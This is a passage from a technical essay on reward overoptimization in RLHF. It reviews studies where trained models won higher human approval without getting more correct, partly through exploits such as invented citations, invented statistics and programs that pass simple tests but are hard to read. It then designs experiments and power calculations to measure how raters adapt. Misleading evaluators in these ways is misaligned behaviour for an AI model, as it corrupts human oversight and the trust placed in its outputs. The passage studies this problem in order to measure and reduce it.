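Training barely improved correctness, but overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points. Evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

This experiment controlled for changes in the raters better than the summarization project did. Wen and colleagues assigned problems at random to 35 evaluators for QuALITY and 10 for APPS. No evaluator knew which policy had produced an output or judged the same question twice. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors when judging the policy after it was trained. The same people judged both policies, so a change in the pool of raters can't explain the increase.

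During the training phase, Wen and colleagues dropped ten of the 45 QuALITY recruits for low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators were probably less easily misled than the original recruits, so a developer who screens less strictly might see more false approvals.

Each set-up compares only two policies, the starting policy and one trained policy, which is too few to fit an overoptimization law. The gain at the start is zero by definition, so the trained policy is the only informative point. Suppose the gain in some score is 0.5 at d = 2. The best-of-n law fits this point exactly with α = 0.5 and β = 0.125, which puts the policy at its peak. It fits equally well with α = 1 and β = 0.375, which puts the peak at d = 1.33, so the policy has already passed it.

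*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compares only two points, before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top evaluator rating, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths became more common on one benchmark. This comparison can show that ratings and honesty diverge, but not the shape of the curve between the two points.

### Substitutes for raters, and a law fitted to human ratings

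Several later studies measure full curves by replacing the raters with a model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) replaces human evaluation with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that agrees with 75.2% of held-out preference labels. Aouad and colleagues use a larger frozen model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes splitting a preference dataset in half, training the policy against a reward model from one half, and testing it with a reward model from the other. This reveals errors that depend on which comparisons the reward model saw but, like any test on held-out labels, it misses weaknesses that the raters shared.

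Human ratings supply the gold standard in a law by Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They start with items that several people have already rated. They then give more weight to items with high proxy scores, using the same exponential tilting as the one-exploit model, and calculate how much the average human rating rises. With distance measured as d = √KL, their law is

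R(d) = Ad + Bd².

This is the best-of-n law with α = A and β = −B. The coefficients come from the ratings before any optimization takes place:

A = √2 E[Js] and B = E[Js²] − ⅔E[Js]E[s³].

E is the average over items, J is an item's human rating minus the mean rating, and s is its proxy score, scaled to mean zero and variance one. A measures how closely the proxy scores and the ratings move together. The first part of B is negative when items with extreme proxy scores have below-average ratings, and the second part corrects for a lopsided distribution of proxy scores.

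These formulas also give exactly the α and β derived earlier for the one-exploit model when approval is the proxy and true quality replaces the human rating. A developer could therefore have fresh and experienced raters judge the same sample from the starting policy, use each group's approval as the proxy, and compare the resulting coefficients before any training. The sample must consist of items with known quality, because other people's ratings could share the same weaknesses.

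The law works only over short distances. Choi and colleagues tested it on summaries, translations and stories, up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, or d = 0.32. The law predicted held-out ratings better than A alone did. But with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the β term lowers the gain at that distance by only 8%, and the gain doesn't peak until d = 2. Tilting a fixed set of items also can't produce exploits that the set doesn't contain. In a small test with actual training, scored by a frozen reward model, the gain was about half the gain predicted from tilting at the same KL divergence.

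The calculation also treats repeated ratings as noisy measurements of a fixed quality, so it doesn't account for raters who change between ratings.

### Why ordinary training can't separate the causes

In ordinary training, the distance d, the date, and the number of optimized responses that raters have seen all increase together. A team that judges each checkpoint as it comes out has had little exposure to optimized responses at the first checkpoint and much more by the last.

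Rating order alone can change the sign of β. In the earlier example, a frozen reward model with w = 1 produces the checkpoints, and average approval is d(1 + w). The evaluators' susceptibility falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 over four weeks. The table shows their average approval when they rate the checkpoints in training order, in reverse order, or in shuffled order across the four weeks.

| d | Training order | Reverse order | Shuffled |
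|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 4.88 | 5.63 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 |
| Fitted β | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |

Every column has the same checkpoints and raters, but approval appears to level off in training order and accelerate in reverse order.

Adding the date to the regression doesn't separate changes in the raters from the effects of optimization if raters judge the checkpoint at distance d in week d. A weekly change in leniency then looks exactly like a change in α. A weekly change in susceptibility adds a term proportional to d times the date, which here is d², so it looks exactly like a change in β. Collecting more ratings in the same order would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

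### A design that separates them

The developer first trains one policy against a frozen reward model and saves checkpoints from the starting policy to well past the expected peak. The developer then uses each checkpoint to answer the same prompts and stores the answers so that all raters judge identical text. All the checkpoints should come from the same optimization method because PPO moves further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for similar quality, as Stiennon and colleagues also found with human judges.

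Next, the developer recruits all the raters at once and randomly assigns them to four groups.

| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Early fresh | no rating work before the test | week 1 |
| Late fresh | no rating work | week 5 |
| Practised | rate responses from the starting policy | week 5 |
| Exposed | rate optimized responses | week 5 |

The two fresh groups differ only in when they are tested, so comparing them measures changes from outside the job, such as the rising standards of Chatbot Arena voters. Unlike the late fresh group, the practised group has done four weeks of rating. The exposed group has done as much work as the practised group but has seen far more exploits, so comparing those two isolates the effect of exposure to exploits.

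In the test, every rater judges responses from all the checkpoints in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. To track changes in the raters as they happen, the developer also shows the exposed group a few responses from late checkpoints in the first week and a few from early checkpoints in later weeks. Raters might remember a response they have already judged, so the developer should use different sets of responses, matched in difficulty, and randomize which set comes first.

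Anchors should include both good and bad responses, each with and without a known exploit. If the exploit is a citation that looks authoritative, some good answers should have real citations and some bad answers should have invented ones. This separates raters who have learned to check citations from those who have overcorrected. The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests other exploits, such as invented statistics and programs that pass simple tests but are hard to read.

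Some of the tasks need known answers. To measure false approvals, the developer should choose questions that every checkpoint gets wrong, so that every point on the curve uses the same questions. Wen and colleagues similarly restricted their false-approval rates to questions that both policies got wrong. The developer can use questions that every checkpoint gets right to tell whether raters have become better judges or just more suspicious.

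The developer can assign conditions as Liu and colleagues did in their quiz. They varied the kind of persuader between people and the direction of its arguments within each person's quiz. The developer can similarly randomize exposure between people and the correctness of responses within each person's test. Liu and colleagues also prohibited web searches and AI tools so that participants relied on their own judgment.

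If raters normally use an AI assistant, the developer should keep the assistant's model version and instructions fixed throughout the experiment. Removing the assistant for a random part of the test would show whether raters have come to rely on it.

A developer should record data on fatigue separately, including each judgment's position in the session and the time since the last break. Mou and colleagues use a suitable framework, in which the correct answers stay fixed while the expert's accuracy depends on position. Accuracy in this framework can fall during the morning and improve after lunch, so the developer should estimate it separately for each part of a session instead of assuming a steady decline.

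The developer should also ask raters who leave to take the final test, and pay them for it. Suppose half the raters falsely approve 20% of wrong answers and the other half, who are more susceptible, approve 40%, for an average of 30%. If half of the second group leaves, the average falls to 26.7%, even though no rater has learned anything. The summarization project's policy of dismissing weak performers could have had a similar effect.

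### The model to fit

For scores on a numerical scale, the developer can fit

y = μ_g + α_g d − β_g d² + (γ₀ + γ₁d)E + (δ₀ + δ₁d)T + rater + prompt + error.

Here y is a rating, and g is the rater's group, with the early and late fresh raters counted as one group. Exposure E is the number of optimized responses the rater has seen since the test began, because the test itself exposes raters to exploits. T is the date.

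Each group has its own α and β. The starting score μ_g absorbs differences in leniency between groups, while γ₀ and δ₀ measure how leniency changes with exposure and date. γ₁ and δ₁ measure changes that grow with d, as a change in susceptibility would. The rater and prompt terms account for generous raters and easy prompts, and similar terms can account for position in the session.

For policies trained with PPO, d log d should replace d², although the evidence for that form is weaker. The developer can leave out one checkpoint, fit both versions to the rest, and keep the version that better predicts the omitted checkpoint. If raters choose between pairs of responses, y is the log-odds that a rater prefers the checkpoint's response to one from the starting policy.

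True quality needs a separate fit based on the known answers. All the rater groups judge the same responses, so there is only one true-quality curve. Any difference between the groups' approval curves must therefore come from the raters.

To test whether the groups have the same β, the developer fits the model once with a separate β for each group and once with a common β. A likelihood-ratio test then shows whether the common β fits worse by more than chance would explain. The test must allow for correlation among each rater's judgments, for example by resampling whole raters.

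Raters can have the same β and still differ in susceptibility. If the exploit grows in proportion to d, average approval for the fixed checkpoints is d(1 + w), so α is 2 for raters with w = 1 and 1.5 for those with w = 0.5, but β is zero for both. The β test can detect a change in w if the exploit becomes common only late in training. For example, if its average level is d²/4, approval is d + wd²/4, and halving w from 1 to 0.5 changes β from −0.25 to −0.125. The developer should therefore test α and β together.

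A difference in β doesn't prove that susceptibility has changed either. With pairwise choices, doubling the noise in raters' judgments halves both α and β. A group with α = 1 and β = 0.25 would then appear to have α = 0.5 and β = 0.125. Both curves peak at d = 2 because α/β is 4 in each case. The developer should compare α/β between groups before concluding that one is harder to exploit.

Averages can also hide a few responses with extremely high approval. Wolf and colleagues faced this problem when comparing reward models, because optimization depends heavily on the highest scores. They standardized the scores so that reward models that ranked policies in the same order counted as equal, then compared the full score distributions. A developer could compare two rater groups in a similar way.

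### How many judgments the experiment needs

Suppose exposure lowers false approvals from 30% to 25%. The starting rate is close to the one in Wen and colleagues' programming task. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.25, the number of independent judgments needed per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

or about 1,250. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

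Judgments by the same rater aren't independent, because some raters are more easily misled than others. If each rater makes m judgments with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,440 judgments, from 122 raters.

The true correlation may be much higher than 0.05. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude's wrong arguments 45.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 31.7 points between people. Each person faced about five wrong arguments, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 24 points. The extra spread implies a correlation of about 0.23 between answers from the same person. Preference labellers may differ less than quiz takers do, but 0.05 still looks optimistic.

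The table shows the judgments needed per group, assuming 20 per rater.

| Change in false approvals | Independent | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 48% | 115 | 220 | 610 |
| 30% to 20% | 290 | 570 | 1,570 |
| 30% to 25% | 1,250 | 2,440 | 6,700 |

The effect in the first row is about as large as the one Wen and colleagues found on APPS. They estimated false-approval rates from about 100 questions per set-up, which is enough to detect an increase that large but not a change of five percentage points.

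When each rater's judgments are highly correlated, hiring more raters helps more than giving each rater more work. At a correlation of 0.23, the case in the last row needs 6,700 judgments if each rater makes 20, but only 2,400 if each makes five, which takes 480 raters. The developer can also test the same people before and after exposure, so that stable differences between them cancel out. But the first test also exposes people to exploits, so the developer still needs a control group.

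These numbers count only judgments of wrong answers. If half the answers in the test are right, collecting 2,440 judgments of wrong answers requires 4,880 judgments in total. At three minutes each, this takes about 240 hours per group. Wen and colleagues' whole study took 150 hours, so the experiment is expensive, but a large developer could afford it.

Comparing β between two groups needs a separate calculation. With checkpoints at d = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the standard error of β is about 0.27 times the standard error of the average rating at each checkpoint. If ratings within a checkpoint have a standard deviation of 1.4, detecting a difference of 0.125 in β takes about 145 independent ratings per checkpoint in each group. Differences in leniency between raters matter less here, because each rater judges every checkpoint. Doubling the range of d would cut the standard error of β to a quarter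 of its original size, provided the same law holds over the wider range.

### Reading the results

Each kind of change should leave a different pattern. In the table, "ordinary anchors" are pairs without a known exploit.

| Cause | Ordinary anchors | Anchors with an exploit | When it appears | Approval curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable raters | no change | no change | never | same α and β in all groups |
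| Fatigue, less consistent | choices move towards 50% | choices move towards 50% | late in a session, gone after rest | α and β shrink by the same factor in pairwise data |
| Fatigue, skimming | better response wins less often | exploit wins more often | late in a session, gone after rest | α shrinks more than β if the exploit appears late in training |
| Pool change | may jump | may jump | when raters are replaced, but not within any one rater | α or β differs between old and new raters |
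| Recovery | no change | exploit wins less often | grows with exposure | lower α or higher β in the exposed group |
| Entrenchment | no change | exploit wins more often | grows with exposure | higher α or lower β in the exposed group |

The last column describes approval, not true quality, so a higher β under recovery doesn't mean that overoptimization has got worse.

Several changes can happen at once. If a pool is recovering but also losing experienced raters, its average wariness may stay flat while individual raters grow warier. The developer can detect this by tracking the raters who stayed and comparing them with the newcomers.

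False approvals can also fall because raters have become more distrustful of all answers. Suppose false approvals fall from 30% to 25%, and approvals of right answers fall from 80% to 75%. The raters have become stricter, but their sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, barely changes, from 1.37 to 1.35. If approvals of right answers instead stay at 80%, sensitivity rises to 1.52, which is evidence of learning.

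### Training against the adapted raters

This design measures how raters respond to a fixed set of responses. Its main gap is that the policy can't adapt to the raters by switching to another exploit or making more use of one they now like more. The design also covers only exploits that are included in the anchors or that cause errors on tasks with known answers.

A further arm of the experiment would test how the policy responds to the change in raters. The late fresh, practised and exposed groups would label the same pairs of responses, with the same number of labels from each group. The developer would train a reward model on each set of labels, then optimize a new policy against each reward model from the same starting point. Known answers would supply the true-quality curves, and raters who hadn't produced any of the labels would judge the policies' responses without knowing which policy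 wrote them.

If exposure has lowered w from 1 to 0.5, the one-exploit model with c = 0.25 predicts a gain in true quality of 2.13 instead of 1.00 at d = 2, and of 3.46 instead of zero at d = 4. The difference is largest well past the peak expected with fresh raters, so training should continue that far.

Wen and colleagues found that false approvals rose much less when they trained policies directly on correct answers than when they used imperfect rewards. Comparison with a policy trained on correct answers would show how much of the remaining damage comes from the raters' labels and how much from other parts of training.

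The developer would also have to repeat each training run, because thousands of judgments of a single policy can't show how much results vary between runs. With eight runs per group, as in most of Wolf and colleagues' set-ups, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a smaller difference would take more runs, however many people judged each response.

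One round of retraining wouldn't capture the full feedback loop between the raters and the policy. In a second round, half of the exposed raters would label responses from the policy trained on their group's labels, and the other half would label responses from the policy trained on the fresh raters' labels. Both halves would do the same amount of work over the same weeks. If the first half became easier to exploit than the second, the cause would be the policy's adaptation to the group whose labels trained it.
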